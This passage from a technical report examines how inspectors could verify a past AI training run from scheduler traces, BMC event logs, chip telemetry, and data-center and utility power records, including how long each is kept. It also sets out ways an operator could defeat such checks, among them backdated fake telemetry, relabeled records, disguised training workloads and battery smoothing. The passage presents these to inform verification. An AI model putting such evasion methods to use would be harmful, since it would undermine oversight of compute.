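| Microsoft, Philly | 3 months, 2017 | 113,000 | User, submission time, start, end and machines for each attempt |
| SenseTime, Helios | 6 months, 2020 | 3.36 million | User, chips and servers, status, times |
| Alibaba, PAI | 2 months, 2020 | 1.25 million | Job name and number, user, status, start and end |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Acme | March to August 2023 | 1.09 million | Scheduler's job data, with hardware measurements and program logs in the wider study |

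A trace shows that the company had data for that period when it prepared the release, but it doesn't show the company's retention rule. The Acme paper, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, came out in March 2024, so the laboratory or its researchers presumably kept some records for at least half a year. They may have collected those records specifically for the study.

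Companies also remove details before they publish their records. Alibaba replaced the names of users and jobs with codes, according to *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020*, the guide to its data. The guide's sample job starts at 4,550,879 and ends at 4,551,416. These numbers appear to be seconds from some starting point, so a reader can tell that the job lasted about nine minutes but not the date it ran. Alibaba's internal records presumably had the real names and dates, and an inspector would need to ask for them.

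The public version of a trace may also be incomplete. The Acme paper counts about 684,000 jobs that used AI chips and 410,000 that used only ordinary processors. The released dataset, *AcmeTrace*, has 470,497 and 410,243. The figures for ordinary processors match, so practically all of the 213,000 missing jobs used AI chips. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as the removal of very short or faulty entries, but an inspector who received a similar extract would want to hear the explanation and check it against the original database.

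Other studies confirm that job size is a good first filter. On a cluster that a single organization used to develop language models, *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that small jobs were the most numerous while large ones took most of the chip time, as on Meta's research clusters. Large jobs also kept their chips busy, while small jobs ran at low utilization most of the time. An inspector who applied one utilization figure to the whole cluster would therefore overestimate small jobs' share of the work.

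An inspector could not convert requests for chips into chip-hours without the jobs' start and end times. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that users of one cluster at a large organization submitted over 28,000 jobs in a week and together requested more than 700,000 chips. The cluster could have had fewer chips than that, because the total counts a chip again each time a new job receives it.

Public traces are now well behind the frontier. In November 2026, *LM-SimBench* (2026) still cited the Acme and Alibaba traces as examples of records from working clusters. Acme's 4,704 A100 chips could have supplied at most about 21 million chip-hours in six months, slightly fewer than in the example run, and the A100s are slower than that run's chips. *LM-SimBench* also contrasts these job-level records with its own data, which link each training configuration to detailed measurements.

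Job records take up far less space than telemetry. The basic *AcmeTrace* download, with six months of job data, is 109 megabytes, while the full dataset with machine measurements is about 80 gigabytes. Chameleon Cloud, an academic service that uses neither Slurm nor Kubernetes to allocate its machines, publishes usage records going back to June 2015. Almost 11 years of records for one of its sites fit into a 21-megabyte file, according to Chameleon Cloud's *Cloud Traces* (2026).

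## Server management controllers and chip sensors

Slurm and Kubernetes job records list the servers that a scheduler assigned to a training run. A small management computer inside each server and sensors on the AI chips produce separate records. An inspector could use these to check whether the servers named in a job record existed and were working at the time.

### A second computer in every server

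A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer in a server that monitors and controls the server's hardware. Sensors report temperatures, fan speeds and voltages to the BMC, as Intel's *System Event Log (SEL) Troubleshooting Guide* (2021) explains. An administrator can use the BMC to restart the server from another building. The BMC works independently of the main processors and the operating system, and it can keep working while the rest of the server is switched off.

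Because of this separation, an administrator who deleted a job from Slurm's database would leave the BMC's records untouched. The same operator usually controls both systems, though, and can replace the BMC's software. (Intel's boards record such updates.)

Administrators usually query a BMC through IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, or the newer Redfish. IPMI is a standard set of commands sent from the server itself or over a network. Redfish uses web requests and returns structured text that other programs can read easily. *Redfish* (2020), published by DMTF, the industry group behind the standard, describes the first version as a secure replacement for IPMI over a network. With either method and the right passwords, an inspector could use a short script to copy the logs of all 1,250 servers in the example run without visiting the machines or interrupting their work.

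### What the event log holds

The BMC keeps a system event log, which survives a loss of power. The log records events such as a temperature crossing a preset limit, a power supply failing or a person pressing the power button. Some Intel boards also record when someone opens the case or enters a wrong password for the BMC.

A standard entry is 16 bytes long. It records the time, the sensor, the type of event and sometimes the reading and the limit it crossed. It has no field for a user, a job or a program.

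A healthy server might add nothing to its log during weeks of training, so a gap in the log does not mean the server was idle. Restarts are easier to see because each one normally adds several entries. An inspector could at least establish that a server was on at certain times, if its clock was right. Some sample entries in NVIDIA's *System Logs* show a time of day but no date, so an inspector could not tell which month they came from.

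That manual covers BlueField, a network card with its own processor and BMC. The card's log also records when a network cable goes down or comes back up, which could help show when a server joined or left a training cluster.

### When the log is full

Event logs are small. One older Intel design could hold 92 entries, or about 1.5 kilobytes, according to Intel's *BIOS Will Display a Warning Message When the System Event Log (SEL)*. Once the log was full, the BMC recorded nothing more until someone cleared it, and Intel advised customers to clear it regularly.

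When full, a linear log stops recording, while a circular log overwrites its oldest entries to make room for new ones. A linear log that filled up in 2024 would contain nothing about a training run in 2026. A circular log would record the run, but later events would gradually overwrite those entries.

In 2017, the developers of OpenBMC, a free software package for BMCs, switched from linear to circular logging, in which new entries replace the oldest ones when the log is full. Goruganti (2017), in *Roll errors after reaching Cap size*, explained that field engineers preferred to record new errors, and that other programs would typically have copied the old ones elsewhere. OpenBMC then kept up to 100 serious errors and 10 informational entries. Two weeks later, Geissler (2017), in *Increase maximum log number from 100 to 200*, doubled the limit on serious errors because the storage had room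 for more.

NVIDIA uses OpenBMC on BlueField, and its log there is also circular. Operators can change the log's capacity, and NVIDIA's sample command sets it to 300 entries. If the new capacity is smaller than the number of entries already in the log, the BMC deletes the older ones, according to a 2024 edition of NVIDIA's *System Log* manual.

Lenovo's version of the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 NVIDIA chips, lets the operator choose a linear or circular policy for the event log, according to Lenovo's *Log Settings*. The operator also sets a maximum size for the BMC's log files and chooses whether the BMC keeps one backup file or none when a file exceeds that size. Without a backup, the old entries are lost. Lenovo's XClarity controller has a single switch for circular logging, and changes to it take effect only after the BMC restarts, according to Lenovo's *IPMI SEL log wrapping*.

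An inspector therefore could not work out what a server's log should contain just from knowing the server model. They would also have to read the server's settings, which the operator may have changed since the training run.

### Clearing and copying

Administrators routinely clear event logs, so an empty log is weak evidence that someone is hiding something. Clearing a log also tends to leave a record. On Intel's boards, the BMC writes a "cleared" entry, which is always the first in the log. The factory also clears the log near the end of production, so the date of that entry shows when the surviving history begins. On Dell's servers, the BMC records the clearing in a second log, with the username and network address of whoever cleared it, according to Dell's *PowerEdge*.

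A copy on another machine would be more useful to an inspector than either of these traces. Lenovo's rack can send its events to a central server, which has room for a much longer history. Anyone who wanted to erase that history would have to delete the copy as well as 1,250 separate logs. Small gaps in the copy could still occur without tampering, because UDP, one of the two methods Lenovo offers for sending events, does not check that each message arrives.

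Sites keep the central copy for different lengths of time, and some may not have one. Intel's boards, for example, send an alert for each event only if an administrator turns that feature on.

### How many days a log covers

An inspector can estimate how far back an event log goes by dividing its capacity by the number of entries the server adds per day. Good figures for that rate are hard to find, and Intel says only that a restart adds "several" entries. If each server in the example run restarts once every three days and adds six entries per restart, it adds an average of two entries a day. The table shows this case, along with a server that adds fewer entries per day and one that adds more.

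| Capacity | Where the number comes from | 0.5 entries a day | 2 entries a day | 20 entries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | OpenBMC's limit for informational entries, 2017 | 20 days | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 92 | Older Intel design | 184 days | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 200 | OpenBMC's main limit from December 2017 | 400 days | 100 days | 10 days |
| 300 | NVIDIA's sample command for BlueField | 600 days | 150 days | 15 days |
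| 1,000 | A setting suggested to an OpenBMC user in 2021 | 2,000 days | 500 days | 50 days |

The last row comes from a mailing list exchange. A user asked whether it was normal for the log to show only ten entries before overwriting them. Writing from a ByteDance email address, Xu (2021) explained in *IPMI SEL Parsing* how to raise the limit to 1,000.

At two entries a day, a circular log with 200 entries would cover the whole 90-day run if the inspector arrived on the last day. Thirty days after the run ended, the log would have lost the first 20 days of the run, and after 100 days it would have lost all of it. With the older Intel design, a log cleared on the first day would fill up on day 46 and contain nothing about the second half of the run.

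The servers with the most faults would lose their history much sooner than average, although they are the most likely to have interrupted the run. Suppose a chip's temperature rises above its limit and falls back every ten minutes. If the BMC records both changes, it adds 288 entries a day, and 200 entries cover less than 17 hours.

Operators would need very little storage to keep all of this. At two entries a day each, the 1,250 servers would produce 225,000 entries over the 90 days, or 3.6 megabytes in the standard format.

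### Readings from the chips

Operators also take regular measurements from the chips themselves, partly to find faults early. Meta attributes over 66% of the interruptions in its Llama 3 training to hardware failures.

A program called DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) reads the sensors and counters in NVIDIA's chips. A second program, DCGM Exporter, publishes the readings in a form that monitoring databases can collect. By default, it publishes 25 measurements, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*. Some of these would be especially useful to an inspector.

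| Measurement | What it could help show |
|---|---|
| Power and total energy | Whether the chip was idle or working hard |
| Share of time busy | Whether any program was using the chip |
| Tensor core activity | How heavily the program used the chip's matrix-arithmetic units, which do most of the work in AI training |
| Memory in use | Whether the chip was holding a large model or dataset |
| Traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between chips | Whether neighboring chips were working together |
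| Error codes | When a chip failed, and roughly why |

Unlike the other measurements, total energy is a running count. An inspector could find the energy a chip used during a run by subtracting the reading at the start from the reading at the end, even if all the readings in between were missing, as long as nothing had reset the counter. At full power, an H100 would use about 1,500 kilowatt-hours in 90 days.

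DCGM Exporter takes readings every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*. Readings at that interval can show when a training run stopped and restarted, but they would not distinguish individual training steps that last only a few seconds. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* calls the default too infrequent for detailed benchmarking and sets the interval to 33 milliseconds, which produces about 900 times as much data.

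Meta has published its own monitoring tool, described in Facebook Research's *nvml_monitor*. By default, it samples each chip every 10 seconds and publishes results every 60 seconds. It can also record the Slurm job number, job name and user with the readings, so an inspector would not have to match two sets of records by server and time. Whoever runs the tool chooses where to send the results, and how long they are kept depends on the storage system that receives them.

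### Fifteen days by default

DCGM Exporter publishes current readings, which are stored in a separate database, commonly Prometheus, a free monitoring program. Prometheus keeps data for 15 days by default if the operator sets neither a time limit nor a size limit, according to its current command reference. The developers are moving the retention setting from the command line to a configuration file, so an inspector should check both places.

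Products that include Prometheus can have a different default retention period. The cloud software company Virtuozzo sets it to seven days, according to its *Configuring retention policy for Prometheus metrics*. Virtuozzo says this may be too short for troubleshooting but warns that keeping metrics longer could fill the disk.

Suppose again that the example run lasted from January 1 to March 31, 2026. In mid-January, with the 15-day default, Prometheus would start deleting readings from the first days of training. On April 1, an inspector would find readings from about March 17 onward, or a sixth of the run. By mid-April, all the readings from the run would be gone.

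Prometheus' *Storage* says that the program can keep years of data if the operator sets it up properly. It also gives a formula for the disk space required, which multiplies the retention time in seconds by the number of readings per second and the bytes per reading. Prometheus compresses its data to an average of one or two bytes per reading. For 10,000 chips with 25 measurements every 30 seconds, the calculation is:

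- 10,000 × 25 ÷ 30 = about 8,300 readings per second
- 8,300 × 7.8 million seconds = about 65 billion readings in 90 days
- 65 billion × 1 or 2 bytes = 65 to 130 gigabytes

An ordinary laptop could store that much data. Five years of readings from the same chips would take up 1.3 to 2.6 terabytes. The 4-terabyte estimate for the example run, based on Lablup's telemetry, covered hundreds of other measurements and assumed no compression. At NVIDIA's benchmarking interval of 33 milliseconds, however, the 90 days of readings would take up about 60 to 120 terabytes, so an operator would have more reason to delete them quickly.

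Prometheus keeps a single local copy of its readings by default, and a disk failure could destroy it. Operators can also send the readings to another database, or run Prometheus as an agent, which forwards the readings and by default deletes its own copy once it is more than four hours old. An inspector who finds only a few hours of readings on a machine running the agent should ask where the older ones were sent.

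The readings could also be false. Prometheus includes a tool for importing old measurements, which helps operators move from another monitoring system. A dishonest operator could presumably use it to insert invented, backdated readings. A central copy made during the run would be harder to falsify if someone other than the operator controlled it, and the building's power meters could provide a separate check on the energy figures.

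### From a reading to a physical chip

An inspector would also need to know which physical chip a reading came from. Server names are not enough, because an operator can change or reuse them.

DCGM Exporter labels every chip reading with a unique code, the UUID. It can also add the serial number of the circuit board that carries the chip, if the operator turns this on. With only the UUID, the inspector would need a hardware inventory that matches each chip's UUID to its serial number. They could then start from a Slurm job record, look up the servers it names, find the UUIDs those servers reported at the time, and compare the serial numbers with the chips in the racks or with the manufacturer's records.

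The BMC can supply part of the inventory, because IPMI includes functions for reading the identity data stored on a server's components. In NVIDIA's sample output for one BlueField card, this data includes the manufacturer, part number, serial number and date of manufacture (January 3, 2023). The identity memory can also be blank, as it was on the board of the user who asked about the ten-entry log in 2021.

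NVIDIA's longer listing of a log entry prints this identity data under the event. The 16-byte entry itself has no room for a serial number, so the program that displays the log must look it up separately, probably when someone runs the program. If technicians replace a part after the event, the listing could show the new part's serial number beside the old part's fault. Replacing the board that holds the BMC would probably remove the old log too.

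Over 90 days, technicians would replace some failed chips, so the telemetry for the example run would contain more than 10,000 UUIDs even if no more than 10,000 chips ever worked at once. An inspector should count the chips that reported at each moment and use the repair records to explain the extra UUIDs.

Routine hardware tests could serve as a second inventory of servers. Meta says its Fleetscanner program tests each of its servers every 45 to 60 days. If Meta stores the results by machine, they should include at least one test of each server that was in use throughout a 90-day run.

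### Reading the example run

Suppose the developer of the example model had kept every chip reading for the 90 days, along with an accurate inventory. An inspector could add up the hours each chip was busy and compare the total with the 20.8 million chip-hours in Slurm's records. If 12,000 chips had been busy and Slurm listed only 10,000, the developer would have to explain the other 2,000. Chips in servers that did not run DCGM Exporter would be missing from the readings, so the inspector would still need to check the racks.

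Tensor core activity would also give a better estimate of the amount of computation than the share of time the chips were busy. If the tensor cores were active 40% of the time and ran at full speed whenever active, the chips would perform the example's 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same reading could mean 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. DCGM can measure some number formats separately, but the default readings do not show which format the developer used.

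If the readings show that 10,000 chips became busy at the same time, fell idle together at each of the 470 interruptions and then started again, the chips were almost certainly running one large job. Matching entries in the BMC logs, such as a power supply failure just before everything stopped, would strengthen the evidence.

Two models of the same size and design, trained on different data, could produce almost identical readings. A developer could therefore present the telemetry from a prohibited model as the record of a permitted one, and an inspector could not detect this from the temperatures, power or error codes. DCGM Exporter can label its readings with a scheduler's job or a Kubernetes pod if the operator sets this up. An inspector could use those labels to find the job records, but users can enter any model name there.

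## Power meters, from the rack to the utility

Readings from the chips' own sensors may last only a couple of weeks, and the operator controls the software that collects them. Meters in the building's power supply produce a less detailed record of the same work. Some of these meter readings last for years, and the electricity company has its own readings.

### From the grid connection to the chip

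Electricity enters a large data center at the grid connection, where the utility has a meter for billing. It then passes through switchgear, a set of heavy breakers that divides the supply among the computer halls and the cooling equipment. The computers' share goes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), battery systems that keep the servers running if the grid fails. Cables or overhead rails called busways carry the power to the racks. In each rack, a power distribution unit (PDU), a kind of industrial power strip, feeds the servers. Power supplies inside the servers convert the electricity to the low voltages that chips need.

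An operator can meter power at every stage from the rack to the utility. Sunbird, which makes monitoring software, says its product can read equipment including meters, branch circuits, UPS units, busways and rack PDUs.

| Stage | Meter | What the reading includes | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility meter | The whole site, with cooling and offices | The utility and its trading partners |
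| Switchgear | Meters on the main circuits | One hall, or the cooling plant | The operator |
| Backup supply | Sensors in the UPS | All the equipment behind that UPS | The operator |
| Rack | Rack PDU | One rack, or each outlet | The operator |
| Server | Sensors in the power supplies | One server | The operator |

Power is easiest to meter at the grid connection, though metering at the chip is the most precise. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data center. Measuring individual chips precisely without relying on their own sensors might require redesigning the servers and putting a device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply.

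A whole-site reading also includes ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, so an inspector has to estimate their consumption and subtract it. In the example run, the chips account for at most 7 of the 14 MW. A 10% error in the estimate for everything else would be 0.7 MW, as much as 1,000 chips use at full power. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the rack PDUs to count chip-hours, which requires much less precision than counting operations.

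### How readings become averages

Data-center infrastructure management (DCIM) software polls these meters, requesting their latest readings at a set interval and storing them. The readings usually travel over SNMP, a standard protocol for managing network equipment, or Modbus, an older industrial protocol. Operators typically poll PDUs every 30 seconds to 2 minutes, according to *Data Center Power Monitoring*, a guide from the database company Tiger Data. A PDU reports current, voltage and total power, and some models also report the power at each outlet.

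A stored reading may show only the power at the moment of the poll, which is how Device42's *Power Monitoring*, the manual for one DCIM product, describes an outlet's power draw. If a training run stopped and restarted between two polls, the database would contain no sign of the interruption.

As readings get older, many products replace them with hourly, daily or monthly averages, which the industry calls rollups. In a manual for a more general monitoring product, Broadcom says that rollups save disk space and improve reports. Fujitsu warns that storing readings for longer reduces the number of devices its software can monitor at once.

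Averaging power readings destroys less evidence than deleting them. An hourly average gives about the same energy total as the twelve five-minute readings it replaces, so an inspector can still calculate how much electricity the racks used. But averaging removes the short dips that would have shown when the run stopped.

An inspector should also ask for an export of the database instead of relying on charts. Device42's charts show the last 24 hours by default. If a user selects a week, the software combines the readings into averages, maximums or minimums, even when the database still has a reading for every minute.

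### How long DCIM software keeps them

Documented retention periods range from days to years. ISPsystem's DCImanager 6 polls PDUs every five minutes and stores the results for one year. It records each outlet for two brands of PDU and only the total for the rest. If the example run lasted from January 1 to March 31, 2026, an inspector who arrived later that year would find five-minute readings for the whole run. The readings would expire between January and March 2027.

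An older Fujitsu product keeps detailed readings for much less time. The *ServerView Resource Orchestrator Cloud Edition V3.1.0 Design Guide* gives the default retention period and the longest period an operator can choose.

| Reading | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Finest (every 5 minutes by default) | 1 month | 12 months |
| Hourly | 1 month | 5 years |
| Daily | 12 months | 10 years |
| Monthly | 5 years | 25 years |
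| Yearly | 5 years | 50 years |

Under the defaults, an inspector who arrived in early May 2026 would find no power data more detailed than daily values. Those would show roughly when the run started and ended, but not its 470 interruptions. Fujitsu recommends monitoring no more than 40 devices at five-minute intervals, so a site with the example run's 625 racks would need a larger monitoring system. The operator can also turn off power data collection by clearing a checkbox.

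Some software stores only a few days of readings on site. In a support exchange titled *EcoStruxure IT Gateway* (DCIM_Support, 2020), a Schneider Electric customer complained that the company's gateway software displayed only three days of sensor history. A Schneider employee replied that the gateway stored eight days but a bug limited the display to three. The gateway also sends its data to Schneider's cloud servers, so an inspector who found eight days of readings at a site should ask Schneider for the rest. Those records would also have the advantage of coming from a company other than the operator.

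Panoramic, which sells power sensors, offers one-minute readings for the latest 90 days and five-minute readings for anything older. On April 1, the inspector could view the whole example run in one-minute readings. Each day after that, another day of the run would be available only in five-minute readings.

With other DCIM products, an inspector who knows only the software's name can infer little about how long readings are kept. Sunbird's Power IQ lets the operator choose the retention period and set the polling interval anywhere from 15 seconds to 24 hours, according to Sunbird's *Features and Benefits* (2024). The *Power IQ DCIM Monitoring 9.3.0 Release Notes* mention separate database tables for raw readings and rollups, so an inspector should ask how long the operator keeps each.

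All these periods are software settings, not the documented practice of any AI laboratory. Keeping more data would take little disk space. One reading every five minutes from each of 625 rack PDUs comes to 16.2 million readings over the 90 days, or about 260 megabytes at 16 bytes each.

### The utility's records

The utility's readings are valuable because they would survive if an operator deleted its own DCIM database. Utilities and electricity traders also have money at stake in each reading, so they have their own reasons to detect errors.

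Electricity companies in Great Britain trade in half-hour periods. Suppliers buy power in advance based on forecasts. A process called settlement then works out the difference between what they bought and what their customers used in each half hour, as ScottishPower's *How does data sharing for customers with smart meters work?* explains. In Texas the interval is 15 minutes. The interface guide for Smart Meter Texas, a service that provides access to meter data, covers 15-minute readings, daily meter reads and monthly billing reads.

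The companies that own the wires usually supply these readings. Under an older edition of the Texas grid operator's rules, ERCOT (2010), only these companies could submit a customer's settlement readings, so a data center could not have submitted its own. The grid operator collected data directly from some other meters, and the ERCOT (2025) edition still has a section on such meters.

Several companies may have copies of the same reading. In Britain, more than 90% of the market supplying large businesses relies on half-hourly data obtained through the company ElectraLink, according to Current±'s *ElectraLink and Elexon collaborate to ensure data accessibility through MHHS transition*. Elexon, which manages the settlement rules, has been moving this data to a new exchange platform. A government that wanted to hide a training run could order the utility to alter its records, but it would also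 have to find and alter any other copies, and more people would know about the change.

The rules on utility records are legal or contractual duties, unlike the DCIM settings. Elexon's *Section U* requires companies in the British settlement system, and their agents, to keep at least 40 months of data. It also lets a company challenge the data behind a settlement result only through a formal dispute, so a later correction should leave its own record. Elexon's *BSC Section U* (2026), the edition in force since September 2026, still has a clause on data retention.

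Companies that use Elexon's new platform must also show that their systems can store its data for at least two years. The platform's own archive keeps data for two years by default, according to Elexon's *DIP CR 0020 Further Assessment* (2026). Elexon has been examining what this storage costs as more companies join, so the period might change.

The main US federal rule, eCFR's *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees*, sets different retention periods for different documents kept by utilities under the jurisdiction of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. State rules may add other periods. Justia's *Texas Administrative Code* requires electricity retailers to keep the records its rules call for, including those needed to investigate customer complaints, for at least two years unless another rule sets a different period.

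| Rule | Records | Minimum period | Covers the example run's last day until |
|---|---|---|---|
| British settlement code | Settlement data | 40 months | July 2029 |
| US federal | Demand-meter records | 1 year | March 2027 |
| US federal | Substation and transmission line logs | 3 years | March 2029 |
| US federal | Monthly revenue summaries | 5 years | March 2031 |
| Texas | Retailers' required records | 2 years | March 2028 |

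The five-year revenue summaries group customers by class of service, so a single data center would probably not appear separately. Substation logs could be better evidence if the site is large enough to have its own substation.

The federal schedule also dates from a time of paper records. It refers to meter "cards" and "charts" and does not mention digital interval readings. But it requires a utility to keep any substitute for a listed record as long as the original, so one year is a reasonable guess for how long a utility must keep a large customer's interval readings.

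Two other provisions of the federal rule would help an inspector. A utility that loses records before their retention period ends must file a certified statement with the Commission within 90 days of discovering the loss, listing the missing records as far as it can and explaining the loss. No DCIM product imposes a similar requirement on its users. A utility involved in a pending government proceeding must also keep all relevant records, whatever their normal retention period. It is unclear whether an inspection under an international agreement would count as such a proceeding.

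The utility's records also have gaps. If a landlord owns the building, the account may be in the landlord's name instead of the developer's. The meter at the grid connection measures only power drawn from the grid. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

### The example run in three kinds of reading

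Suppose the example run is the only load on a meter and draws a steady 14 MW while the chips are working. Over 90 days, the meter would produce 25,920 five-minute readings, 8,640 quarter-hour readings or three monthly totals.

The load would drop from 14 MW to 8 MW at each interruption if an idle H100 drew 100 watts and everything else on the site kept running. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle A100 chip. The table assumes 470 interruptions of ten minutes each, as in the Slurm example.

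| Record | One interruption | What an inspector could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 25,920 five-minute readings | At least one reading near 8 MW | Start and end of the run, nearly all the interruptions, total energy |
| 8,640 quarter-hour readings | One reading of 10 MW, or two that are slightly higher | Start and end within a quarter of an hour, most interruptions, total energy |
| Three monthly totals | No visible change | Total energy only |

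The inspector could use the five-minute readings to confirm almost every job record by comparing the 471 start times in Slurm's database with the times when power rose. If someone had deleted the Slurm records, the inspector could use the power readings to estimate when each attempt began and ended, but not who ran it.

Quarter-hour readings are nearly as good for this purpose, but interruptions of two or three minutes would be hard to find because each would lower the average by only about 1 MW. In Britain's half-hourly data, a ten-minute interruption would lower a single reading from 14 to 12 MW.

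The monthly totals would be about 10.4 gigawatt-hours for January, 9.4 for February and 10.4 for March. The 470 interruptions together would reduce the three-month total by 1.6%, and a change in the weather could easily alter the cooling load by as much. An inspector could not work out the size of the run from a monthly total alone, because 20,000 chips running for half of January would use as much electricity as 10,000 running for the whole month.

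An inspector can estimate chip-hours equally well from any of the three records, because they all give the same energy. Dividing 30.2 gigawatt-hours by 1.4 kilowatts per chip gives the example's 21.6 million chip-hours. But if the inspector knew only that each chip and its share of the site drew between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the estimate could be anywhere from 18.9 to 25.2 million. To narrow that range, the inspector would need to know more about the servers and the cooling, since more frequent readings would not help much.

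Few sites run a single job. If the example run shared a meter with 86 MW of other work, an inspector might still find the 14 MW increase at the start, but routine changes in the other work could hide many of the interruptions. The run would account for 14% of the monthly totals, but the inspector could not identify it from them. Readings from the rack PDUs would separate the run from the other work, provided the inspector knew which racks it had used.

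### Telling training from other work

Five-minute readings would show that a large group of machines worked and stopped together, but not whether they were training a model. Researchers have had more success identifying training with much faster measurements.

In large training runs, the chips usually pause about once a second to exchange results, and they draw about 30% less power during the exchange. Power use during inference is less regular, because requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length.

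*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports the most precise readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, at 10 million samples per second. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for language models that were not in the examples it learned from. The clearest sign of training was a short, quieter phase at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights. Accuracy changed little when they kept only one sample in 256, but that is still about 39,000 samples per second.

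In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari read the chips' own sensors once a second and combined power with other measurements, such as utilization and memory use. Their data covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. Sites already collect similar data, but an operator could replay old readings from permitted work.

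In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a meter for a whole site, which is closer to what an inspector might install. They simulated the power draw because companies do not release measurements at that scale. In the simulation, one large job used 90% of the computing power and several smaller ones used the rest. They then looked for a rhythm of about one cycle per second, using a method from sonar that can follow a rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

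| Study | Measurement | Samples per second | Time observed | Result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 10 million | 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip sensors | 1 | 15 to 60 seconds | 98.2% average accuracy | 42.6% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | 20 | 5 minutes | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in 5 minutes, 87% in a day |

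The percentages are not directly comparable because each study used different workloads and disguises. The site-meter result is the least certain. Kimpson and colleagues based the training side of their simulation on a published model, but they had to devise the inference side themselves and did not check it against real measurements.

Kimpson and colleagues also found that a site meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds the method did no better than chance.

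DCIM readings are too infrequent to capture a one-second rhythm, which requires a reading at least every half second. The shortest polling interval in Sunbird's product is 15 seconds, 30 times too long, and a five-minute interval is 600 times too long. The accuracy figures in the table therefore do not apply to the records that sites and utilities keep today. An inspector who arrived after the run could not recover the rhythm from five-minute readings by any method.

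Storing more frequent readings would take little space. A site meter that took two readings per second would produce 15.6 million readings in 90 days, or about 250 megabytes. A duty to keep power readings would achieve little unless it also specified how often the meter must take them.

The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising a training run slowed it by 28 to 69%. The method that was hardest to detect mixed long stretches of inference with brief updates to a small part of the model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight methods and found that only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well against a site meter. With that method, the chips ran at full speed, but the model learned less from each calculation. In a test with a very small model, the most effective version required 93% more computing to reach the same result. Even so, 13% of the simulated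 runs escaped detection for a full day, and nearly all of those would have escaped longer observation too.

An operator could also put batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth the rhythm in the power readings. Some sites may install such batteries anyway, because large swings in demand cause trouble for the grid. An inspector would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips. Other work that repeats on a regular cycle, such as running a finished model on a large batch of documents, can also resemble training and cause false alarms.

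### From energy to operations

Even a perfect power record gives only a loose limit on how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 chips and found that one 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Across all number formats, the range was 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. An operator could therefore do its declared work with unusually little energy, use the energy saved for hidden work and still have a plausible electricity bill.

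The researchers calculated how much hidden work a verifier could not rule out. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of a chip's capacity, and the hidden work could equal 116% of that capacity. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses faster 8-bit arithmetic. The 116% figure is an upper limit that may be impossible to reach in practice, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

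The example run is close to the worst case because its declared work uses 40% of the chips' 16-bit capacity. If the A100 measurements also held for H100s, the operator could hide up to about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations according to the researchers' formula, more than two and a half times the 3.1 × 10²⁵ it declared.

The limit on hidden work becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it should have used. With that and other restrictions, Kimpson and colleagues lowered the limit to 5.9% of capacity. For the example run, this would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 15% of the declared total. A past run could be checked this way only if the developer had kept everything needed to rerun it.

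## Oak Ridge National Laboratory's archive of operating data

An inspector who wanted job records, chip readings and power readings for the same training run would usually have to collect them from separate systems with different retention periods. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, keeps all three in one archive. Its main supercomputer, Frontier, has about 9,600 servers and uses Slurm to schedule jobs, according to *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies* (2025).

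The best description of the archive is *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, a 2024 paper by Shin, Osborne and colleagues on the laboratory's staff. The paper reports that the archive took in 4.2 to 4.5 terabytes a day from the whole computing center. It also lists how long the laboratory keeps each class of data, which documents the practice at one site.

### Why the laboratory keeps so much

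Some of the reasons concern daily operations. When a scientist's job fails, support staff can see the job, the storage system and the system logs on one screen. They used to check several systems or ask a specialist. *STREAM*, a 2023 paper by Adamson, Osborne and colleagues on the archive's message system, mentions a program that combined live readings from Summit, the laboratory's previous flagship, with weather forecasts to save power on cooling. Job histories also help with reliability. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) used job histories from Frontier to study how failures and badly timed checkpoints reduce the machine's useful work.

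Troubleshooting mostly needs recent data, but the laboratory keeps readings for years because it uses them to plan its next supercomputer. Staff have to divide a fixed budget between processors, memory, network and storage, and they base the decision on years of records of what scientists did with the previous machine, so the data "outlives its originating system", as Shin and colleagues put it.

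The laboratory also keeps more than a decade of usage figures for projects and users in the system it uses to report to its sponsors. The system compiles these figures from the job logs of several schedulers. An inspector could therefore look up how much computing a project had used on a machine that no longer exists.

### Four tiers of storage

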